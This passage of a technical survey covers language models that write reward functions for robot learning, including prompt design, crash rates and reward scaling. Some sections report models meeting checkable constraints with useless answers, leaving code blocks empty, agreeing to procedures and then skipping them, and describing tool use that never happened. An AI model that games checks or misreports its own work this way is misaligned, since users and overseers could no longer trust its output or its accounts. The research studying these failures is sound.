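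Two effects that partly cancel out make real models depart from the simple calculation. Models meet each constraint less often when a prompt contains more of them, and their failures tend to fall on the same prompts. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that came alone. If that rate had held and failures were independent, it would have met all six constraints in 91% of six-constraint prompts. Its rate fell to 85.8% with six constraints, which would give only 40% under independence, but the actual figure was at least 50%. Failures cluster because some prompts are hard in every respect and because a single mistake, such as a wrong number of sentences, can break several constraints at once. The average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.067, and Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, but even weak clustering adds up over many constraints. Xu and colleagues also found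 that models did better than independence predicts, by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three.

The two studies disagree on whether adding constraints makes each one harder to meet. In ComplexIF, the success rate per constraint stayed between 33% and 40% as the number of constraints rose from one to three. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could meet all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This filter would remove hard constraints more often from tasks with several constraints, and so hide a decline. Vasileva did find a decline, but it was partly due to the limit on output length. With each added constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 73% of its success rate in the main test and 88% when it was allowed longer outputs.

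Success rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure, such as an exact number of sentences, as for constraints on wording, such as including a given word. Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference. Giving them five attempts let them handle one or two more constraints, but the gain was only about two-fifths of what five independent attempts would bring, because models tended to repeat their failures. Eureka's 16 requests for the same reward function may therefore protect less against a misread prompt than 16 independent attempts would.

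### Meeting the constraint with a worse answer

A response can pass every check and still be useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This reply met the constraint and would get full marks on the IFBench benchmark, but the judges rated it 2.00. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more IFBench constraints tended to give worse answers.

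Training on such constraints appears to be one cause. Yoon and colleagues trained five small models, or versions of models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a reward that depended only on program checks. After training, the models met the constraints on 45% of IFBench prompts, up from 27%, but the average quality of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, answer quality fell by an average of 2.05 points.

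This is the reward hacking described in the first section, with a language model as the agent. Goldstein and colleagues observed it in a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. By step 180 of training on checkable constraints, the model earned the maximum reward, and its median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. When the same model was trained on LIFT's own tasks, where most of the reward depends on covering the requested content, its responses did not shrink like this.

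Yoon and colleagues first tried to prevent it with a bonus for responses that were likely under the original model given only the request, without the constraints. But the trained model earned the bonus by writing long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its answers became even worse. The researchers then limited the bonus to a range of likelihoods. For each prompt, the original model writes one response with the constraints and one without them. The likelihood of the first sets the lower end of the range, and the likelihood of the second sets the upper end. A response within the range earns the bonus if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above the range earns nothing. With this reward, the five models met the constraints on 35% of prompts, and their average quality was 4.59, about the same as before training. The researchers had to repair their reward twice, which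 they did by reading outputs and measuring quality separately, while Eureka makes such repairs automatically.

Models can also take such shortcuts in code. In Vasileva's tests, 82% of the responses that passed a constraint requiring code blocks contained empty blocks.

### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Some instructions specify how a model should do a task, and the finished response may not show whether the model followed them. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave file-reading tools to six models from 2024 and 2025 and compared what they wrote with the log of what they did. When asked to check 50 files, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions to read them one by one but read them in a batch each time. None of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions that used the default wording of the instruction.

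The result is less general than it sounds because Shin's default wording, "check these files", names no procedure, so it's unclear how clearly the models had been told what to do. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of cases, though GPT-4o never did. Another task provides better evidence because it had no batch tool. The models had to scan documents for personal data, mask it and then analyse the text, but they skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. When asked to record a reason for each decision, however, they complied 97% of the time. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not the order of steps, which is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

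*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) found a related problem in reasoning models of that period, many of which described web searches or tool use that had not taken place. Both studies tested older models, but they give reason not to take a model's account of its own work as evidence. The same caution applies to the analysis that Eureka's model writes before each revision, since the new code may not be based on it.

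### The instructions in a reward-design request

A request for a reward function typically contains four kinds of instruction. For the key-and-door task, they might look like this:

| Instruction | Example | Closest constraints in the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (the function's name and inputs) | Define `compute_reward(state, action)` | Exact phrases |
| Allowed variables | Use only the agent's position, the key and the door | Required and forbidden words |
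| Return format | Return the total and each component separately | Lists, tables and structured data |
| Task intent | Fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal quickly | Required content, in part |

The benchmarks cover the first three fairly well, although they mostly test them in prose. A program can check whether a model followed these instructions, and many violations make the code crash.

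Intent is the least covered because the response alone doesn't show whether the model has met it. A reward function captures the intent if an agent trained on it behaves as the designer wanted, and a program that could measure this would be the fitness function F. Vasileva notes that choosing constraints a program can verify excludes qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, and the same choice excludes intent. LIFT's judged constraints come closest to covering intent, but they check whether a text covers a given point. A reward function with bonuses for the key, the door, the goal and every forward step covers every point in the description, but an agent trained on it would still learn to wander.

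Benchmarks also assume that the instruction says what the user wants, which was not true of the DoorCloseInward description in Eureka's tests.

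## Turning a task description into a reward

A task description is usually much shorter than the reward function written from it. "Open the drawer" names only the result, but the reward function must also specify where the hand should go, how far the drawer must open and how much each part of the work is worth. In 2023 researchers tried three ways of leaving these details to a language model: they asked it to judge the agent's behaviour directly, fill in a template, or write the whole reward program.

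### A model that judges the behaviour

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 itself as the reward function. At the end of an episode, a script writes a prompt with four parts: the rules of the task, the user's description or examples of the behaviour they want, a text account of what the agent did, and a question about whether the behaviour fits. Another script turns the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent trains on this number. The model applies the description to every episode, instead of translating it into reward code once.

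This suits goals that are hard to put into a formula, such as a style of negotiation. In the main experiment, an agent named Alice bargains with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. The user wants Alice to be stubborn, competitive, versatile or a push-over, and supplies three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation. Kwon and colleagues wrote an exact definition of each style (a stubborn Alice keeps repeating the same proposal), but used it only for scoring, not in the prompt. GPT-3's labels matched the definitions 90% of the time. The agents trained on those labels behaved as intended 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the definitions themselves. When a small supervised model trained on the same three samples supplied the labels instead, these figures were only 50% for the labels and 33% for the agents.

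The explanations provided much of the information. In another game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. A user who turns down $20 out of $100 might want at least 30%, at least 60% or exactly half, and it's impossible to tell which from one unexplained example. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from a prompt with a single example, the accuracy of GPT-3's verdicts fell by 32% on average.

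GPT-3 was better at defining a goal than at applying it. Kwon and colleagues described games in which two players each choose an action, named a well-known goal, such as equal rewards for both players, and asked GPT-3 which outcomes met it. GPT-3 defined three of the four goals correctly and the fourth partly, but only 61% of its answers contained no wrong outcomes. When the prompt didn't include a goal, 19% did. Kwon and colleagues had tuned the prompt's wording on one of the four test games, so the 61% may be slightly too high.

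Ten people each chose a negotiating style and explained three examples of it. They rated the resulting agent 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for an agent trained with the yes and no labels swapped. The agent with swapped labels is an easy baseline to beat, so the study shows that the examples influenced the training, but not how precisely.

A single yes or no per episode is a sparse reward, and sparse rewards stopped agents from learning the larger key-and-door task. The method also needs hand-written scripts for each task to turn episodes into text, and the model must judge every training episode. For the two simpler games, Kwon and colleagues avoided most of this querying during training by collecting GPT-3's answers in advance.

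### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, see the large number of queries as a drawback and ask the model for a reward function before the robot moves. Their system uses GPT-4 in two steps. The model first receives the user's sentence and a template that describes how this kind of robot can move, and fills in the blanks. For a four-legged robot, the blanks include the height and tilt of the torso, the direction it faces and, if needed, the position of each foot. The model then turns the completed description into calls to ready-made functions, such as one that gives a reward when two objects are close together.

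The result always has the same form:

R = −(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …)

Each d measures the gap between a quantity and its target, and each w is the weight of that gap. If the target torso height is 0.3 metres, for example, the robot loses reward as its torso moves above or below that height. Yu and colleagues chose default weights that give the components roughly equal influence. GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch components off.

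A planning program called MuJoCo MPC uses this reward to control the robot without training an agent. It searches for the sequence of actions that would earn the most reward over the next few moments, carries out the first action and plans again. The robot therefore starts to move soon after the instruction, and the user can correct it while watching. Yu and colleagues used four successive instructions to teach the simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

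Some of their instructions are indirect. For "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun", the model has to infer that the robot should face east. This was one of 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. The system reliably solved 90% of them, while a baseline in which the model called movement commands directly solved 50%. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from using rewards, because Yu and colleagues designed the functions available to the model in both systems. The baseline had only three commands for the four-legged robot: face a direction, walk, and set the joint angles of a leg.

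A comparison with a version that skips the template is more informative. When asked to open a drawer, this version often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The template makes that omission unlikely because its required first line specifies where the palm should move. The people who wrote the template had already worked out that the hand must go somewhere first. They also stated in the prompt that the four-legged robot's torso is about 0.65 metres high when it stands on two feet, which is one of the 17 tasks.

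The template is also the system's main limit. Each new type of robot needs its own template, and an instruction such as "walk gracefully" doesn't fit any of the blanks. The reward also can't change over time, so the model cannot set one goal until the hand holds an object and another afterwards. This may be part of why Ma and colleagues found that Language to Rewards performed far worse than Eureka on complex tasks.

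### Writing the whole function

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as unrestricted Python code. The user's instruction is a single sentence, such as "Pick up cube A and move it to the 3D goal position." Eureka gives the model source code from the environment, but Text2Reward gives it a compact summary, written as Python classes by someone who knows the environment. The summary includes, for instance, the robot's gripper, whose openness runs from 0 to 1, and a function that checks whether the robot is holding an object. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects and includes a suggestion to reward a task in stages. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.

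Rewarding a task in stages requires "if" statements, which the sum in Language to Rewards cannot include. To test how much these statements matter, Xie and colleagues took expert-written reward functions for six tasks, removed every "if" and added up the remaining components. The altered functions did about as well as GPT-4's on three easy tasks but failed on three harder ones. The experts had not chosen their weights for a plain sum, so better weights might have made some of the failed functions work.

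The main test compared GPT-4's reward functions with expert-written ones on 17 object-handling tasks in two robot simulators. On 13 tasks, GPT-4's functions led to similar or better success rates and learning speed, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the experts' functions. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert function, including a backflip for a one-legged robot. Xie and colleagues watched videos of the resulting policies and judged that they succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. A real robot arm then used policies trained in the simulator to pick up and stack cubes.

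In one version of the method, the prompt also includes an expert's reward function for the most similar other task. This example clearly helped on two tasks, mainly because GPT-4 copied its division into stages. GPT-4's function for moving a cube to a goal has different weights from the expert's and did better, so Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can tune weights. But its weights of 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp are exactly those in the expert's function for lifting a cube, which was probably the example in the prompt.

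*DrS* (2024), which presents a way to learn rewards from success signals on related tasks, notes that Text2Reward assumes access to the task's source code and a pool of instructions with matching reward code. GPT-4 can do without the pool, since the version with no example did well on many tasks. The environment summary is harder to avoid, and writing it takes some of the expertise that the method is supposed to replace.

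### Comments as further instructions

Users often notice what they left out of an instruction only after seeing the result. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward function that would make the four-legged ant robot lie down, without specifying which way up. After watching the trained robot, they asked for the other orientation, and GPT-4 wrote a new reward function that produced it.

In a second example, the instruction was complete but the robot still failed. The task was to stack cube A on cube B and let go. GPT-4's first function included letting go in its test for success, but the trained robot placed the cube correctly and kept holding it. The function gives almost 3 points per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for a finished stack. Letting go anywhere else loses the points for gripping, which may be why the robot never learned to release the cube.

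Xie and colleagues then commented that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4 raised the reward for a stacked and released cube to 10 and added a penalty of 3 for gripping a cube that was already in place. The robot then succeeded some of the time. A second comment asked for a denser reward to make success more stable, and GPT-4 added components for opening the gripper and for holding the cube until it reached the target.

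Over two such rounds, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt for the first function included an expert example, and rose less when it didn't. Xie and colleagues tried three initial functions of each kind. They describe the method as suitable for people who don't know programming or reinforcement learning, since commenting required seeing only videos and learning curves. But they wrote the comments themselves, and few people outside the field would ask for a denser reward.

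### One task, four prompts

In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the task description the same and measured how much the rest of the prompt matters. They ran a small version of Eureka's loop on the task of rotating an object with a robot hand's fingertips, without resting it on the palm. The hand may face up or down, so it can drop the object if its grip is loose. The environment has over 70 variables, whereas Eureka's own examples have about 10, according to Field and colleagues.

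With Eureka's original prompt, the models often used variables of the wrong type or wrote code with syntax errors. Field and colleagues made two changes. First, they listed every available variable and its type in the line of code that defines the reward function's inputs. Eureka shows only a generic example of this line, so the model has to find the variables in the source code.

The second change concerned a bonus B for reaching the target orientation and a penalty P for ending an episode early, for instance by dropping the object. In the original setup, the environment adds a fixed bonus to whatever the model has written:

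total reward = model's reward + B

A bonus of 10 hardly matters if the model's reward components add up to 100 per step, but it far outweighs them if they add up to 0.1. In the new setup, the reward function takes B and P as inputs, and the model sets their scale.

Field and colleagues tested five models with each of the four combinations. They ran the search five times for every pairing of model and prompt, with 20 candidates per search, for a total of 2,000 reward functions. They then repeated training with the best function from each pairing, for about 50 times as many steps. The task score counts the target orientations the hand reached, and the solve rate is the share of episodes with a score above 1.

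| Model | Both changes | Scalable bonus and penalty only | Variable list only | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

No model succeeded without the scalable bonus and penalty. GPT-4o, Gemini and o3-mini also failed without the variable list, but it made no difference to the solve rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. The best policy from each successful pairing of model and prompt completed between 5.1 and 5.5 full rotations per episode, and the best policies from the other pairings stayed below 0.2. So the prompt determined whether a model could solve the task, and the choice of model mostly affected how often it did.

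The bonus probably mattered more than the penalty. The best function from each model multiplies the success bonus by between 5 and 50, which suggests that the original fixed bonus was too small. The weight given to the penalty varies much more. GPT-4o and o3-mini used it at full size, Gemini multiplied it by 0.001, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama left it out. Field and colleagues always added the two together, so they did not test either one directly.

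The second change also gave the models information. Field and colleagues write that they did not reveal the conditions for success and failure, and the prompt does leave out the code that checks them. But it includes the line that calls this code, which names inputs such as the success tolerance, the positions of the object and the goal, and the number of fingertips in contact. A model could guess much of the fitness function from these names.

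The runnable rate was 93% for DeepSeek-R1, 92% for o3-mini, 76% for Gemini, 63% for GPT-4o and 45% for Llama. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had low solve rates even though their code ran most often, so most of their errors must have been in what the code rewarded. GPT-4o's solve rate of 84% is higher than its runnable rate, so the two percentages must have different bases, and the 84% can't be the share of all its functions that were good.

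### Shorter code and a real hand

Field and colleagues compared these functions with a human-written one from earlier work on the same task. The human function has 111 lines and uses 66 variables, while the best functions from the five models have 24 to 43 lines and use 5 to 12 variables. Part of the difference is that the human function also decides when an episode ends, counts successes and records statistics, which other code does for the models' functions. Many of its variables also appear to be weights and thresholds, which the models wrote into their formulas as plain numbers. Even so, the models' functions are simpler, with four to six components, while the human function has more than a dozen.

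For the test on a real hand, Field and colleagues chose the reward functions from GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The policies in the simulator could use the object's exact position and speed, which a real hand doesn't have. So for each one, a second policy learned to imitate it using only fingertip touch sensors and the positions and movements of the joints. The real hand then rotated ten objects, including a plastic lemon and a rubber duck, around three axes, with the palm facing up and down. Each attempt lasted at most 30 seconds.

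| Reward function | Rotations in simulation | Seconds before failure in simulation | Rotations on the real hand | Seconds before failure on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The simulation figures are for the best policy from each function, before the imitation step. On the real hand, all three models' functions led to more rotations than the human one, and DeepSeek-R1's led to 38% more. The human function did slightly better than all of them in one of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. Field and colleagues kept the rest of the training process from the earlier work, which should favour the human function. But each model's function was the best from a large search, and they tested only one policy per function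 on the real hand, so luck in training could explain some of the differences.

The ranking by how long the object stayed in the hand reversed between simulation and reality. The policy trained with the human function held the object longest in the simulator but failed soonest on the real hand. Field and colleagues suggest that policies trained with the models' functions move faster and react more strongly to small changes in contact. This would cause drops in the simulator, where contact signals are abrupt, but help on a real hand, whose soft sensors give smoother signals. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

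### What the description leaves out

The task description in Text2Touch is to move objects to a target position and orientation by regrasping them. It does not mention effort, speed or keeping the object off the palm. DeepSeek-R1's best function includes a small penalty for touching the object with anything other than the fingertips, so the model added this from its general knowledge or from the variable names. None of the five best functions penalises effort or fast movement, while the human function penalises both. This is consistent with the faster motions and earlier drops in the simulator. The search was unlikely to correct the omission, because its fitness score counted only the targets reached.

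A model can also reward something the user did not ask for. In Text2Reward, GPT-4's reward function for opening a cabinet door gives 1 point per step whenever the door is still. This is presumably there to reward a robot that opens the door and then stops, but a robot that never touches the door gets the points too. The policies still learned to open the door, because an open door gave somewhat more reward than a closed one.

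More detail can prevent such gaps, but its effect depends on what it describes. Text2Touch gave the models a list of variables they could use and left the method of solving the task open. The template in Language to Rewards prescribed part of the method, which helped with the drawer. Field and colleagues tried several wordings of the task description and found that simpler ones were unclear and very detailed ones introduced human biases. They give no measurements for this, and their chosen wording closely follows that of the earlier work.

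A case from Text2Reward shows how such a bias can arise. Given the instruction to turn on a faucet and an expert's reward function for another task, GPT-4 wrote a function that rewards turning the handle only while the gripper holds it. Requiring a grip makes sense for picking up a cube, and the code closely resembles the expert's function for that task. But a robot can also turn a faucet by pushing the handle from one side. Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a function that rewards turning whether or not the gripper holds the handle, and this function did better.

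## Writing a reward as code that runs

GPT-4's faucet function ran without an error but rewarded the wrong way of turning the handle. Plenty of evidence shows that language models can write working programs, but there is much less on whether they choose numbers that an agent can learn from, because ordinary coding tests don't require this.

### Measuring code by running it

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests then call the function with known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

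A model writes something different each time, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct attempt. If 3 of 10 attempts pass and k is 5, then 21 of the 252 selections contain no correct attempt, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

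Extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick the correct one. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gave a small model 100 school maths problems. The model solved 58 in a single attempt, and at least one of four attempts was right on 79. But choosing the most common of the four answers solved only 62. For programming problems, unit tests identify the correct attempt. For a reward function, the closest equivalent is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's fitness score.

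### Coding ability in late 2026

HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code, and researchers have moved on to harder tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can resolve real issues, such as bug reports, in existing software projects. According to Kaliaperumal, the best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. On a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%.

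Newer models have similar coding scores. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 70 and GPT-6 Astra 67 on an index of coding tasks, with each model running in its own company's coding tool. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164 on a different scale.

Results from daily work vary more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives a rate of 29% for building environments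 for training or testing models. Of the listed tasks, this is the closest to reward design, since a reward function is part of a training environment.

These percentages are hard to apply directly to reward functions, because building an environment is a much larger job than writing one function and the agents had to finish it without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Still, the figures suggest that models with near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified do not do as well on every kind of research code.

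### How a reward function differs from a benchmark problem

A reward function is short, often only a few dozen lines, and current models can easily write that much code. The difficulty lies in the interface and the lack of a test for correctness.

The interface is the set of variables and functions that the code may use. Each simulator has its own, which may not have appeared in the model's training data. Eureka's prompt also requires the code to work with TorchScript, which compiles a limited subset of Python so that it runs fast. The simulator computes rewards for thousands of robots at once, so a variable called "distance" contains thousands of numbers. A valid Python line such as "if distance < 0.05" then crashes, because the condition may be true for some robots and false for others. The model has to use a function that chooses a result separately for each robot.

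A quick test can show that a reward function returns a number, but not that the number is useful. A unit test for usefulness would need a known right answer, and nobody knows the right reward for a robot hand that holds a cube at a certain angle. Many different functions can teach the same task, and Booth and colleagues found that the same function can rank high with one discount factor and low with another.

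### A generated reward, part by part

Ma and colleagues print one of Eureka's reward functions for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. It has the parts that most generated rewards share:

| Part | In this function |
|---|---|
| Variables read | Orientation of the object and of the target, the object's spin speed and position, positions of the fingertips |
| Components | Closeness to the target orientation, closeness of the nearest fingertip to the object, a penalty for spinning |
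| Scaling | An exponential for each component, with temperatures of 30, 10 and 5 |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 |
| Returned record | The total, and the value of each component under its name |

In symbols, the total is

0.5 × exp(−30r) + 0.3 × exp(−10f) − 0.2p

Here r is the gap between the two orientations on a scale from 0 to 1, f is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is the spin penalty. The exponentials turn gaps of any size into values between 0 and 1, and the weights set how much each value counts. In this function, the temperature multiplies the gap, so a higher temperature makes the reward fall faster as the gap grows.

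The returned record contains the components before weighting, so a spin penalty of 1 in the record lowers the total by only 0.2. A model that compares the components in the training record has to account for the weights itself.

The function runs but has two faults. Its spin penalty is backwards in the same way as the one described earlier, and it can miscalculate r. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and flipping all four signs describes the same orientation. The function multiplies each of the object's numbers by the target's corresponding number and adds the products. If the object is exactly on target but the signs are opposite, this sum is −1 instead of 1, r is 1 instead of 0, and the hand receives almost no reward for a perfect result. The formula that Ma and colleagues gave to the Language to Rewards baseline for the same hand does not have this problem.

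As printed, an earlier version of the function added the fingertip distance itself to the reward, so the hand scored higher when its fingers were farther from the object. The search later replaced this distance term with the exponential.

### When the scale is wrong

The earlier version also had a temperature of 20 for the orientation component. For an object half a turn from its target, r is 0.5, so the component pays exp(−20 × 0.5), or about 0.00005. With a temperature of 2, it would pay exp(−1), or about 0.37. Both versions run perfectly and both pay 1 at the target, but they give very different guidance on the way there:

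| Gap | exp(−20 × gap) | exp(−2 × gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.4 gains 0.0003 in reward under the steep version and 0.08 under the gentle one, about 280 times as much. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, and the other components vary by far more than 0.0003 from step to step, so it learns almost nothing from the steep component until it happens to get close to the target.

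Multiplying the component by 1,000 would not fix this, because the problem is the shape of the curve. The gain at a gap of 0.5 would rise to a useful 0.3, but the component would then equal 1,000 at the target and outweigh everything else in the reward.

The best temperature depends on how far away the agent is. For a component exp(−kd), where d is the gap and k the temperature, the gain from a small step towards the target is proportional to

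k × exp(−kd)

This is largest when k = 1/d, so the best temperature is 2 at a gap of 0.5 and 20 at a gap of 0.05. A gentle curve helps the agent find the target and a steep one helps it settle there precisely, so a designer who wants both can add the two curves together.

In the printed example, the search instead raised the temperature from 20 to 30, which lowers the reward at half a turn to about 0.0000003. The component gives no useful guidance for large rotations, but training can still work because the object may start closer to some targets or turn towards them by accident.

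### How often the code crashes

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, compared how often generated reward functions fail to run. Their own system, CARD, writes one candidate at a time and revises it with automatic feedback. They tested it against three earlier methods on 12 robot-arm and object-handling tasks, half from a benchmark called Meta-World and half from one called ManiSkill2. Where a method had to write its own code, it used the same version of GPT-4 and the same description of the environment. The table gives the share of programs that failed:

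| Method | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2% | 11% | 6% |
| CARD | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| Eureka | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 47% | 48% |

Language to Rewards has the lowest failure rate because the model only chooses settings for ready-made functions. Most of Text2Reward's failures came from undefined variables or from code that did not follow the required template. These are partly failures to follow instructions. CARD's prompt, for example, forbids inventing variables.

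The other methods are harder to compare because Text2Reward's figures cover only first attempts, while those for Eureka and CARD also include revisions, which start from code that already runs. Text2Reward also normally sends errors back to the model for repair, so 48% is not the share of runs that end without a working function.

CARD's published failure rate is 12%, against Eureka's 17%, but this lead may not be real. CARD's rate was zero on eight tasks and 25%, 25%, 40% and 57% on the other four. A CARD run needs three working programs, one initial version and two revisions, and these percentages match one, one, two and four failures alongside three successes. If so, the test covered only 44 programs, and 8 of them failed, which is 18%. The published figure is lower because it gives all 12 tasks equal weight, although the tasks with more failures also had more programs.

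These figures all come from a 2023 model. In Text2Touch, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini produced code that ran more than 90% of the time, with the original and improved prompts combined. Code from current models probably crashes even less often, given their results on coding benchmarks, but a new simulator can contain names and rules that were not in their training data.

### Checking a program before training

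Most crashes are easy to detect before training starts. A thorough check has three parts:

- Restricted execution: the system runs the code in a separate process with a time limit and without access to files or the network. An endless loop or a harmful command then can't affect anything else.
- Dummy inputs: the system calls the function with made-up values of the right type and shape. Undefined variables and mismatched types show up within seconds, often without starting the simulator.
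- Output checks: the system confirms that the function returns an ordinary number for each robot, together with the named components. A component such as 1 ÷ distance works at a distance of 0.5 but gives infinity at 0, so the dummy inputs should include extreme cases.

If a program fails, the system can show the model the error message, as Text2Reward does, or ask for a new program. Sun and colleagues chose the second option for CARD, which runs each program briefly and replaces it if it crashes, trying up to ten times. They argue that a model may change the logic of the reward to fix an error. For example, if a program crashes because the variable for a handle's angle does not exist, the easiest repair is to delete the component that rewards turning the handle, which makes the reward worse.

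This is a reasonable concern, but Sun and colleagues did not compare the two options experimentally. A model that starts again may make the same mistake about the interface ten times, while an error message at least identifies the missing variable.

Some faults pass all of these checks. In one of CARD's runs, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for unlocking a door that listed a component for orientation but never implemented it. The final version of the function also has a bonus, meant to encourage the gripper to close, that is proportional to 1 − |g|, where g appears to be how open the gripper is. According to the prompt, g ranges from −1 to 1, so the bonus is largest when the gripper is half open.

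The system could catch some of these cases by computing each component for a few dozen plausible states, including some close to success, and printing the smallest and largest values. This would make it easy to spot a component that is always zero, or an orientation reward that stays below 0.001 until the object is nearly on target. The check requires no training, but someone has to supply the states.

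### What sixteen attempts buy

Eureka's batches of 16 guard against crashes even when most programs fail. At Llama 3.1's runnable rate of 45% in Text2Touch, and with independent failures, the chance that all 16 crash is

0.55¹⁶ ≈ 0.00007

This is about one batch in 14,000. On average, about seven of the 16 candidates would run.

The calculation is too optimistic if the rate varies between tasks. Suppose that a model's code runs 85% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. The average is still 45%, but on each hard task all 16 candidates fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. With Text2Reward's prompt, Sun and colleagues found that 14 of 16 programs crashed on the door-unlocking task, compared with 4 of 16 on opening a cabinet door. At the door-unlocking crash rate, all 16 programs in a batch would fail about 12% of the time.

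A candidate that runs must also lead to a good policy. If 45% of candidates run and one in five of those leads to a good policy, 9% of all candidates are useful, and a batch of 16 contains no useful candidate 22% of the time. If every candidate ran and one in five still led to a good policy, that figure would fall to about 3%. Better code generation therefore helps even when almost every batch contains a candidate that runs.

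Sampling looks less expensive than it used to because language models have become much cheaper. Sun and colleagues counted about 663,000 tokens for a Eureka search and 14,000 for a CARD run. At the price Kaliaperumal gives for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, 663,000 tokens cost less than $4, even if all of them are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

Training takes far longer. In Sun and colleagues' setup, training one policy took between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card, so 80 candidates would take at least 40 hours if they all ran. A program with a badly scaled component wastes more time than one that crashes, because it uses a full training run instead of a few seconds.

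### Separating structure from numbers

A reward function has a structure (the variables and components it uses and how they fit together) and numbers (its weights, temperatures and thresholds). In Eureka, the model rewrites both at once, so a good structure with poor numbers can score below the other candidates in its round and be discarded.

R* (Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately. (The name is unrelated to the symbol for the best reward function in the first section.) *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main techniques. For the structure, R* exchanges parts between the syntax trees of different reward functions. A syntax tree breaks a program into nested pieces, such as a function, the formulas in it and the terms of each formula. Exchanging whole pieces avoids the broken lines that would result from cutting and pasting text at random places.

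For the numbers, R* uses preferences, which are judgements about which of two attempts at a task is better. A small example shows how a preference can set a weight. Suppose a reward function has the form w₁a + w₂b, and that the components a and b add up to 3 and 1 in the better attempt and to 1 and 4 in the worse one. The better attempt earns more if

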